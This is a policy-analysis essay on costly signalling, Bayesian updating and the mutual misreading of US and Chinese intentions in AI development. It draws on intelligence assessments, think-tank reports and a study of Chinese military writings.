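A costly signal is an act that shows intent because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. For example, a state might cut its military spending, pass up an easy chance to expand, or join an institution that limits what it can do. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

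Offensive realists reply that almost no signal is both convincing and safe to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, call this the "Goldilocks problem". When two states distrust each other deeply, cooperation is too dangerous even for a peaceful state, but when cooperation is safe, a hostile state will also cooperate and wait for a better opportunity.

Kydd's answer is a model in which two states deal with each other twice. Each is either peaceful or hostile, and neither knows which the other is. Yoder and Haynes use these payoffs for the second deal:

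| Outcome for a state | Peaceful state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The first deal has the same payoffs multiplied by a factor α, so α = 0.5 means that half as much is at stake. Let t be the chance, before they start, that the other state is peaceful. If t is below 50%, these payoffs imply that peaceful states will cooperate in the first deal and hostile ones will not when

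2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

If too little is at stake in the first deal (α is below the lower limit), a hostile state does better by cooperating at first and betraying its partner when more is at stake. If too much is at stake (α is above the upper limit), a peaceful state has too much to lose by cooperating. Between the limits, only a peaceful state cooperates, so cooperating proves that a state is peaceful. The upper limit is always higher than the lower one, so a suitable first deal exists however little the two states trust each other.

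| Chance that the other state is peaceful | Stakes of a first deal that would reveal it, compared with the second |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10–11% |
| 10% | 20–25% |
| 20% | 40–67% |
| 30% | 60–150% |

In theory this solves the Goldilocks problem, but the range becomes extremely narrow when trust is low. No diplomat can tell whether an issue is worth 10% or 12% of one that has not yet come up.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As it predicts, peaceful players recognized each other best when the first deal had medium stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case assumptions make no sense for fully rational states but may describe how people actually think. Governments could do better than the laboratory players because they have intelligence agencies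 and years of experience with each other, or worse because they have far more to lose.

Patell and Guest explain two reasons why AI makes signals harder to believe. They call the first the "power shift" problem. If powerful AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, a hostile state loses little by behaving well until it has that AI. In Kydd's model, this makes α small. Suppose t is 20% and the future stakes are ten times as large as anything the two countries can negotiate over today. Then α is at most 0.1, well below the 0.4 needed, so a state's good behaviour today proves little about its intent.

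The other reason, the "type shift" problem, is that a state may not stay peaceful. New leaders may take over, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once they have overwhelming power. Kydd's model assumes a state's type is fixed. The type shift problem is a stronger form of Rosato's objection about future intentions, and signals about today's leaders can't fully answer it.

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) show that two states that both want only security can remain fairly likely to fight even when they deal with each other repeatedly. This can happen if one state can mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one and the other does not know about the mistake, even when such mistakes become very rare. Kydd had found that conflicts between such states should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves, but that result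 need not hold when states interact repeatedly.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A government has to act before this debate is over, so it must decide under uncertainty. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50 units if the rival is hostile. The precaution is worth taking, on average, if the chance that the rival is hostile is above 2%, because 2% of 50 is 1. Few analysts could put that chance below 2% for a major rival, so this calculation nearly always favours the precaution.

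It leaves out the possibility that the rival will respond. Suppose that a rival that is not hostile has a 20% chance of taking fright and starting an arms race, at a loss of 30. This adds an expected cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6 if the rival is not hostile, so the precaution pays only when

50p > 1 + 6(1 − p)

This simplifies to 56p > 7, so p must be above 12.5%. A planner who thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival is hostile should take the precaution in the first case but not in the second.

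Of these inputs, only the cost of the precaution is likely to come from a source as reliable as a budget. The loss from an attack, the loss from a race, the chance of provoking a race and the chance of hostility are all guesses, and the threshold is sensitive to them.

| Change to the second example | The precaution pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.5% |
| Chance of provoking a race is 10% | 7.5% |
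| Chance of provoking a race is 50% | 25% |
| Precaution works only half the time | 23% |
| Attack would cost 500 | 1.4% |
| Attack and race would each cost 500 | 17% |

People who say that surprise may be fatal are in effect assigning a larger loss to an attack. If that loss is 500, the precaution is worthwhile once the chance of hostility reaches 1.4%. But an arms race might also end in a catastrophic war, or in the release of an AI system that nobody can control. If the loss from a race is also 500, the threshold rises to 17%. As both losses grow further, the threshold settles near 17%, because it then depends almost entirely on how likely the precaution is to provoke a race. Extreme stakes therefore justify acting on a small chance of hostility only if the loss from an attack is much larger than the loss from a race.

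The example also simplifies by assuming that a hostile rival would race whatever the planner did, so the precaution does no extra harm in that case. It puts all rivals into two groups, although a real government might be hostile over Taiwan and cooperative on pandemics.

An estimate of p may also combine several separate doubts. A Chinese planner who fears American domination through AI has to ask whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether it would then threaten China's survival. If the planner gives these a 40%, 50% and 20% chance, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the combined chance is 4%. That is enough to justify a precaution that provokes nobody but too little to justify the provocative one. Patell and Guest use the same three doubts to argue that the United States might only have to make China somewhat less afraid, rather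 than prove its restraint beyond question.

### How much a chip build-up proves

New evidence can move p from one side of the threshold to the other, but most of what analysts see about AI should move it very little. Suppose an analyst thinks that a rival is as likely to be hostile as self-interested, and then learns that it is buying advanced chips on a huge scale. A hostile state would do this with a probability of 0.9. A self-interested state would do it with a probability of 0.7, because it also wants chips for its businesses, its scientists and its own defence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the new chance of hostility:

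(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

A hostile state would be expected to build up its chips, but so would most other states. Analysts forget to estimate the probability that a self-interested state would do so, here 0.7, more often than any other probability in the calculation. An analyst who agrees about how hostile states behave but puts this probability at 0.2 would conclude that the state is hostile with a probability of 82% instead of 56%.

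The starting belief matters even more. An analyst who begins at 90% moves to 92%, and one who begins at 10% moves to 12.5%. Both can say the evidence suggests the adversary is hostile, but they remain almost as far apart as before. The second analyst is now exactly at the threshold in the earlier example, so a small change in belief can still change a decision. In such a case, officials should know they are acting mainly on their starting guess.

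The absence of a build-up would be stronger evidence. A hostile state would refrain from one with a probability of 0.1 and a self-interested state with a probability of 0.3, so an analyst who had thought the two equally likely would lower the probability that the state is hostile to 25%. Analysts may miss such evidence because nobody reports that a rival did not build a data centre.

*Against Optimism* considers the optimists' argument that several weak clues can add up. Five clues as weak as the chip build-up would raise the probability that a state is hostile from 50% to 78% if the clues were independent, but they rarely are. A state that orders a million chips also needs buildings, power stations and engineers, so an analyst who counts all four as separate signs of hostility is counting one decision four times.

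Better evidence comes from acts that would hurt one kind of state much more than the other. This table uses invented probabilities to illustrate this, and each row starts over with the two kinds of state equally likely.

| Observation | Probability if hostile | Probability if self-interested | New chance of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares that its AI programme is peaceful | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
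| Buys advanced chips on a huge scale | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Hides malicious code in the rival's power grid | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Moves many of its best chips and engineers from business to secret military work | 0.5 | 0.15 | 77% |
| Warns the rival about a flaw in the rival's grid | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Admits foreign inspectors to its largest data centres | 0.05 | 0.3 | 14% |

A state that mainly wants to become richer would try to avoid moving engineers into secret work, because that slows economic growth. An aggressor would be reluctant to warn others about a flaw, because that gives up a means of attack, or to admit inspectors, who might find things it needs to hide. None of these acts is conclusive evidence of intent. A frightened state may also move its engineers into military work, and a hostile one could admit inspectors to some data centres while it builds others in secret. An agency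 with limited staff would still learn more by looking for such acts than by refining its count of the rival's chips.

### Preparing for the worst without believing in it

People buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down. Similarly, if a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of hostility is above 2%, a planner who puts that chance at 5% should take it, and should also tell ministers that the rival is probably not hostile. Officials who confuse planning for an attack with expecting one may reject a cheap precaution because they consider an attack unlikely, or may start to describe the rival as an enemy because their own plans assume an attack.

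Some precautions are much less likely to provoke a race than others. A country that repairs its software, stores vaccines or buys backup generators for its hospitals threatens nobody, so the threshold stays close to 2%. Cutting off a rival's chip supply or breaking into its networks in advance gives even a peaceful rival good reason to worry, so a country should require much stronger evidence before doing either. Mearsheimer and Rosato would object that the line between defence and attack is blurred, and they have a point, since a country with well-protected networks can attack others with less fear of retaliation. But these measures still differ enough in how threatening they look to affect the calculation.

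*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) mainly calls for readiness for events, although its title sounds like a worst-case reading of a rival. Its examples are the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but did not plan for the most challenging forms they might take. They also write that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, and they recommend "humility and caution" in debates over strategy.

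None of this requires believing that China intends to attack. But Chorev and Predd want Washington to identify steps that would reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". A plan to keep hospitals running during a cyber attack is unlikely to alarm Beijing, but a crash programme to build more powerful AI might, so officials would have to justify the programme separately.

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make a stronger assumption about people. They want the United States and its partners to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. This is a safe assumption, since some people would certainly use AI to do terrible harm, but by itself it implies nothing about the aims of any particular government. They also plan for the loss of control over a highly capable AI system, a danger that requires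 no hostile intent.

They go further on hostile states, which might secretly develop models very different from those of Western companies. They propose that governments guard against surprise by working with companies to build and test models designed to do serious harm. They call this a "morally challenging necessity" and compare it to vaccine research, in which scientists handle dangerous pathogens to find protection against them.

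Building harmful models for research could show how much damage an attack would do and which defences help, which is useful whatever the rival intends. Zelikow and colleagues also hope to learn the signs that others are building such models, so that intelligence agencies can look for them. Those signs would reveal a capability but very little about intent. If a defensive country needs harmful models for its research, a Chinese programme of the same kind could be defensive too. The signs would be about as likely to appear if China's intent were defensive as if it were offensive, so by Bayes' rule an analyst who saw them would hardly change their belief about that intent.

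For the same reason, Chinese analysts could easily mistake the American programme for preparation for an attack. Zelikow and colleagues would keep the most sensitive work within a small group of allies but welcome China in wider discussions of AI safety. These discussions might make a misreading less likely, although China would still have to take the purpose of the secret work on trust. The proposal is easiest to defend if the government treats it as a precaution and weighs the risk of provoking a rival against its benefits.

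### When self-interest leads to a race

A self-interest reading can be as worrying as a worst-case one. Mearsheimer's theory assumes that states care above all about survival, and he predicts fierce competition because he thinks dominance is the safest position. He and his critics disagree more about what states' interests require than about whether states follow them.

A government that expects a rival to dominate it has strong reasons to race. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States would soon have AI powerful enough to threaten China's survival, they might cut back on safety tests to catch up, or even attack American data centres, without any wish to rule other countries. Patell and Guest warn of both reckless development and preventive attack, in which a state strikes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In this case, an American analyst who asked only whether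 China wanted to expand would correctly conclude that it did not, but could still be surprised by a war.

Self-interest can also slow a government down. Leaders who depend on tight control of their army and public information may see an AI system they can't reliably command as a threat to their rule. They might delay it for that reason alone, even with no concern for the rest of the world and no agreement with a rival. Foreign analysts might then mistake the delay for a lack of ability, or suspect the leaders of hiding something.

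A government can fear both falling behind a rival and losing control of its own AI. It might rush to build military AI while holding back any system its officials struggle to control. Analysts could then expect either a race or restraint, depending on which of these policies they saw. To predict what the government will do when the two fears conflict, they need to know which is stronger. The best evidence would be a case in which it had to choose between keeping up and keeping control.

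## How Washington and Beijing read each other's AI aims

American intelligence agencies believe that China wants to replace the United States as the leading power in AI. Chinese military writers fear that the United States will use AI to make its lead impossible to close. Both can point to published plans and fast-improving technology, but much of this evidence would look the same whether the other country was acting out of fear or ambition.

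### What American intelligence agencies have concluded

In its Annual Threat Assessment, ODNI (2025) judged that China "almost certainly" (95 to 99%) has a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". It thought the Chinese army "probably" (55 to 80%) plans to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on computer networks.

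ODNI cited the rapid appearance of many Chinese models, work on mass surveillance and "intelligent weapons", and government investment of hundreds of billions of dollars in priority technologies. It added that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property, and that Chinese entities were involved in as many as 80% of American economic espionage cases as of 2021. These facts are better evidence of effort and ability than of purpose. The investment also covers microelectronics and biotechnology, and the espionage figure is not limited to AI. ODNI may have stronger evidence that it keeps secret, but readers of the public version can't weigh it.

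The 2030 goal needs little secret evidence, because China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan in 2017 to make the country an AI superpower by that year. ODNI's judgement that China aims to "displace" the United States is uncertain. A country can want to lead in AI for its own prosperity and defence without caring much whether the United States falls behind, although the two aims may look the same from Washington.

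The 2026 written assessment put more weight on how China uses AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the agencies' description of China as "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to both houses of Congress. On 18 March, she told senators that China was "the most capable competitor" in AI (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). A day later, she told House members that it also "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). She didn't say how likely it was that China had this aim, so a listener could take it as a fact. The difference between the two speeches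 probably reflects how her staff edited them, since the agencies are unlikely to have changed their minds overnight.

In both speeches, Gabbard also said that China wants more power partly "to fend off threats" to its interests, and that it regards the United States as a potential adversary. The agencies therefore see both fear and ambition in Chinese policy. In Glaser's terms, China could be greedy, worried about its security, or both, and these judgements don't establish which motive is stronger.

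Small changes in wording can turn evidence of capability into evidence of intent. Gabbard told both committees that "cyber actors" had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from governments, hospitals and religious institutions by making threats about their data. Defense One called this a "China-run" operation. That passage of Gabbard's published text doesn't mention China, so readers of the article would have seen a claim about Beijing's conduct that she had not made.

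Some critics consider the agencies too mild. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praise the assessment's treatment of AI but complain that it "hedges" on current cyber operations and on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and believe the United States keeps underestimating its adversaries. But hedging may be the honest response to thin evidence, and analysts who drop a justified hedge make their report less accurate, even if it becomes clearer.

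### From a wish to lead to a race

The claim that China wants to lead in AI by 2030 is much weaker than the claim that it is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Rendall and colleagues. AGI would do most mental work at least as well as people. The commission was recommending an American programme, but by calling it a race, it assumed that a rival was already racing to build AGI. ODNI's published judgement about China's influence by 2030 doesn't establish that China is doing so.

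Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in more detail in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of the lead to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence. They add that it assumes Washington could then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules, and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety at all.

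In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development but argued that the size of the American lead over China limits how far American labs can slow down. For example, if both countries are improving at the same speed and American labs then halve their pace while Chinese labs keep theirs, China would catch up in 16 months if it is now eight months behind, or in three months if it is six weeks behind.

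The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the lag, and it depends on Chinese labs continuing at full speed. They might be unable to, because if the leading labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to learn from them. Chinese leaders might also choose to slow down if they shared the worry about control. Amodei's argument therefore includes a judgement about Chinese intent, although it sounds like a claim about capability.

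Other executives have made broader claims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, as arguing that either the United States will "own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies sold services to the Pentagon, whose AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that actions that "slow geopolitical rivals" are important.

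Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, asserted that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century", according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. His claim and Karp's are about what the winner of a race would gain, so they aren't evidence that China is racing. Wang's claim about spending can at least be checked, but it depends on whether private money counts. By 2026 American technology companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, so a threefold Chinese lead in total spending is very hard to believe.

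National security officials sound less certain than the executives. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior leaders in the field for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*. The interviewees feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to watch their citizens, suppress dissent and manipulate a population into supporting a war. But none of them was confident that they could predict the future or knew the best policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

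Several interviewees thought adoption would matter most. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology.

Pruet and colleagues also explain why a government might worry about a rival's research even if the rival had no hostile plan. They imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, the science would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century, and submarines that navies had expected to stay hidden for decades might become easy to find. Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, so a country that had them would have to consider whether its rival could disarm it. The example is hypothetical, and OpenAI benefits from the paper's conclusion that governments need more technical information from AI labs. Still, the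 example shows how faster science could alarm a military planner before anyone builds a weapon.

Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, offers a full worst-case reading in which an attack comes as American forces mobilize. In this scenario, Chinese-made equipment inside data centres destabilizes the power grid across 20 states, hackers blind American missile defences, and the Chinese army uses a stolen American model to disable forces in the Pacific. Feith writes that "we have already seen pieces of each one" of such scenarios. That makes each piece more believable, but it is little evidence of how likely they all are to happen together and work.

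ODNI's closest judgement in 2025 was that Beijing "could consider" aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure to deter or disrupt American military action if it believed a major conflict with Washington was imminent. The attack Feith describes also comes when forces are already mobilizing. Both accounts therefore describe what China might do when war is close, and neither shows that it wants to start one.

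### The case that China is not racing

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of China in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of those actors probably believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

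Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal (Chan, 2026). He described a "full-stack approach", in which China develops everything from chips to applications and treats AI as a tool for other purposes.

Chan had made a similar case in March in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A summary of the same title from UDLAP Observatorio Global lists three of these races. Chinese firms compete to do more with less computing power, to get people and businesses to use AI, and to build it into physical products. Meanwhile, American companies spend heavily on data centres in pursuit of AGI. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, also says the two countries are heading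 for different goals. It adds that Chinese leaders are open to the idea that sharing what they learn may serve their own interest.

These accounts share a weakness, which is that China may be showing restraint only because it lacks chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by a research firm that specializes in China, attributes the focus on cheap, widely used AI largely to constraints such as American export controls. Brookings attributes it to both constraints on industry and Beijing's own policy. A government that lacks the chips to race will look much like one that doesn't want to race. If the shortage ended, only the government that didn't want to race would be likely to carry on as before.

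### Testing both readings on the same evidence

The two readings use much of the same evidence.

| Evidence | If China is racing to displace the United States | If China mainly wants adoption and control |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for 2030 | A deadline for overtaking | A target for using AI across the economy, society and defence |
| Spending | The state invests hundreds of billions of dollars | The money covers many technologies, and AI firms concentrate on efficiency |
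| Chip policy | China needs its own chips to win | China needs its own chips because the United States may cut off supplies |
| Military programmes | The army is speeding up its work on AI | The known uses don't require superintelligence |
| Company statements | People in China have begun to discuss superintelligence | Companies can have aims that the state doesn't share |
| Safety rules | China wants other countries to adopt its rules | Leaders want AI that they can control |

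China's 2017 AI plan fits the adoption reading somewhat better. It calls for "deep integration" of AI with the economy, society and national defence, and it was written years before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic. But cooperation between military and civilian developers is one of the plan's six main tasks, so an emphasis on adoption doesn't imply a purely civilian programme.

China's chip policy is weak evidence for choosing between the two readings, because a government with either set of aims would fund advanced chipmaking. ODNI reported in 2025 that China had made advanced 7-nanometre chips with older equipment, would struggle to mass-produce them at high quality, and was researching chips as small as 3 nanometres.

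Evidence about military purchases is thin on both sides. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) finds that China "continues to accelerate" military AI, and that its announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader. That budget also pays for ships, salaries and missiles, so it doesn't show how much the military spends on AI. Rising purchases of AI for targeting or logistics would be evidence of military ambition, but only weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because narrower systems can do those jobs.

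Statements by Chinese companies give some support to the view that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues note a possible exception to their own view, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence." American labs talked about superintelligence for years before their government did, so Chinese companies could plausibly influence Beijing in the same way. Such talk may also be aimed at investors and engineers, so state money or chips reserved for superintelligence would be stronger evidence.

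Each side can also treat the other's safety work as a cover for seeking influence. ODNI mentioned China's AI governance initiatives in the same paragraph as China's alleged strategy to displace the United States. American officials presented the AI Partnership for Defense, a group the Pentagon started in 2020 to promote responsible military AI, partly as a way to counter China's "surveillance state". Rules can both protect people and spread a country's influence, and proposing them requires little sacrifice. Rules that delay a country's own most profitable or powerful models would be stronger evidence of its intent.

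The best public evidence that Beijing is not racing for AI dominance is that leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights. A government that expected AI to bring lasting dominance would have a strong reason to stop them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that a racing government would allow publication, and a 90% chance that a government interested mainly in adoption would. An analyst who had thought the two equally likely would then lower the chance of a race from 50% to 25%. However, a racing government might also allow publication while its models were behind, to gain users and influence abroad. A sudden ban on publication would be stronger evidence of a race than another speech about AI leadership.

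The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and how China distributes them could be another clue to its aims. A government racing to build the most powerful AI would want to concentrate the chips in one or two labs for very large training runs, while one that cared more about adoption would let many firms use them. The distribution would not be conclusive, because the strongest labs also need chips to serve ordinary customers.

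ODNI judged that China wants to be the most influential AI power, while Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing to superintelligence. Both can be right, because cheap models and wide adoption could bring influence without superintelligence. The 2026 assessment's phrase about adoption "at scale" is close to Chan's description. Public evidence gives much less support to the commission's picture of a race to AGI. But if Danzig is right about assimilation, Washington should not be especially reassured by a China that excels at adoption.

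### What Chinese military writers see in American AI

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, the best available study of the Chinese side, examines 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022, which are all those in China's largest academic database with the words for both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The articles contain more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Their authors are mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, most of them at Chinese military institutes, universities and companies. The study combines a full reading of the articles with software counts of words and the words next to them.

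Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States. It comes up more often than all other countries combined, and "USA" is among the 20 most frequent words, excluding those that appear in every article. The writers treat the United States as a rival, a standard for measuring China's progress and a model to copy. They mostly discuss how to catch up rather than overtake, and some say China also trails Israel and Russia in the practical use of military AI.

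The first article, published in 1988, urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" about American software that helped managers and commanders make decisions. Interest then stayed low until 2015. In late 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had introduced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use new technology to preserve the American military advantage. Many Chinese strategists concluded that the United States meant to use AI to widen its lead. In 2017 a writer at a state-owned electronics company warned that "being backward means being under the control of others".

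The second shock came in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game that began in China. In the most cited and most downloaded article in the sample, Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese army's National Defence University and his co-authors explain how AlphaGo works and argue that the same methods could transform military decisions. Hu wrote elsewhere that China had been able to catch up gradually in mechanized and computerized warfare, but he feared that with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first.

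Chinese military writers counted AlphaGo as American progress with military value, although DeepMind, a London lab owned by a private American company, had built it to play a game. This was a reasonable view of capability, since methods for choosing moves can be useful in planning a battle. It would have been a poor guide to the American government's intentions, because the government had not built the program.

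As evidence of intent, many of the writers pointed to two White House reports on AI, also from 2016, which they took as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China published its own national plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts found strong similarities with the American reports in goals and details. American readers then treated the Chinese plan and its 2030 target as proof of Beijing's ambition. Washington thus found evidence of a threat in a plan that was Beijing's response to the threat it had seen in American research policy.

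Not every Chinese writer was alarmed. Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the army. Such caution is rare in the sample, but the search method probably made it look rarer than it is, because people who write articles about intelligent warfare tend to believe in it, while a sceptical officer may write about tanks or training instead.

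The word counts show how much attention the United States receives, but not how hostile the writers think it is. Foreign authors may cite the Pentagon often because it publishes so much about its plans and the material is easy to find. Warnings about backwardness can also help researchers win funding, and an army research fund supported the AlphaGo article. Its authors, like American contractors, may sincerely believe in the danger even though they benefit from warning about it.

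The study's biggest limitation is that its articles are too early to reveal much about how Chinese strategists responded to the first wave of US chip controls, introduced in October 2022, or to ChatGPT, which appeared a month later. The articles are also public, and the study treats them as insight into the Chinese military's thinking, not as the military's official position.

### Export controls as evidence of intent

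American officials generally describe the chip controls as a limited measure to protect national security. ODNI wrote in 2025 that the breadth of China's technology drive makes it harder to keep such restrictions narrow. But a Chinese official who suspects the United States of wanting to hold China back has little reason to accept the American explanation, because the chips used for military AI are also used in hospitals and factories.

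ODNI appears to understand Beijing's suspicion. It reported that Beijing believes the United States is leading an effort to damage China's foreign relations and overthrow the Communist Party, and is using Taiwan to undermine China's rise. The Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, responded to the 2025 assessment by accusing the United States of having long "hyped up" the China threat as an excuse to preserve its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*.

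Beijing also answered the controls in December 2024 by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chip makers use. ODNI recognized the ban as a response to American chip controls, but also treated China's dominance in critical materials as a "particular threat". Beijing presumably sees a similar threat in the American position in advanced chips. Each government can regard its own restrictions as protection and the other's as coercion, and the facts of the trade fit both views.

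In its latest report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon tried to reassure Beijing by writing, "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'*). A government that did want to strangle China would probably say the same, so the statement should change few minds in Beijing. The H200 sales are better evidence of American intentions, because the United States gave up some of its advantage in chips by allowing them. A Chinese planner who assumes the worst could still conclude that Washington wants to keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers and cut them off later.

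The controls may also worsen the security dilemma if Beijing responds by spending more on its own chips and Washington takes that spending as a sign of ambition. To avoid that mistake, American analysts would have to estimate how much China would have spent without the controls, which is difficult because China already wanted greater self-reliance before 2022.

### Public words and private views

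President Trump's statements support two different readings of American policy. "We are leading China by a lot," he says in a clip that opens the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* Rendall and colleagues quote him in September as insisting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Trump believed this literally, he would be expected to keep the best available chips away from China, yet his administration has loosened the controls on them. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Trump may mean the slogan mainly as an argument against regulation at home, or he may think the chips he lets China buy are too weak to matter.

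The published intelligence assessments are also an imperfect guide to what the agencies think. Gabbard told Congress that the 2026 edition followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, so its order and emphasis partly reflect his policy. Defense One noted that the 2026 assessment barely mentioned AI in election interference or disinformation, if at all, though officials had discussed it at length in 2024. The Trump administration and its party had since dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation. The agencies may have changed their view of the danger or decided it was unwise to publish that view.

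Public assessments also affect budgets. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expects the emphasis on AI to pressure the government to reconsider its research cuts. This link to funding gives agencies, companies and universities a reason to repeat the most alarming passages, though it doesn't mean the analysts exaggerated.

Chinese leaders also speak to several audiences. Xi has called the struggle over innovation a "front line", according to Williams (2025) in The Washington Quarterly, while China's embassy tells Americans that they exaggerate the threat from China. Both statements could be sincere if Xi believes China is defending itself. Beijing has repeatedly called for international rules on AI, including military AI, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue. Both steps are easy to take, so a government could take them even if it wanted to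 slow its rival while continuing its own work.

Beijing publishes nothing like ODNI's yearly assessment, so foreign analysts can't tell whether Xi's advisers consider American dominance through AI 10% likely or 90% likely. The 140 articles are only a partial substitute, because officers who publish openly know that foreigners and their own superiors will read their work.

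## Why judgements of a rival go wrong

The public evidence about Chinese and American aims in AI is so thin that two careful analysts can read it in opposite ways. Their conclusions then depend heavily on what they already believed, where they work and who benefits from the answer.

### Fitting the news to the theory

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that decision-makers fit new information into beliefs they already hold, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. He cited an experiment in which two psychologists showed playing cards to people, with some cards in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognize the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had identified one odd card correctly, they spotted the others much faster.

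Jervis doesn't think it is necessarily irrational to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. A scientist who gave up a theory after every strange measurement would make no progress, and an analyst also has to allow for a rival's attempts to deceive. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis points out that he fitted each Nazi action to his own beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did, so being right about one rival is poor evidence of an open mind.

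Jervis thinks, though, that people more often cling to a belief for too long than drop it too soon. Contrary evidence usually arrives in small pieces, and each is easy to explain away. Suppose an analyst believes that China is racing to build superintelligence. When Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the analyst decides that the labs want influence abroad. When Beijing proposes safety rules, the analyst calls the proposal propaganda, and when a lab delays a model, the analyst blames a shortage of chips. An analyst who considers these explanations one at a time can miss how unlikely they are to all be right. If each has a 50% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is 12.5%.

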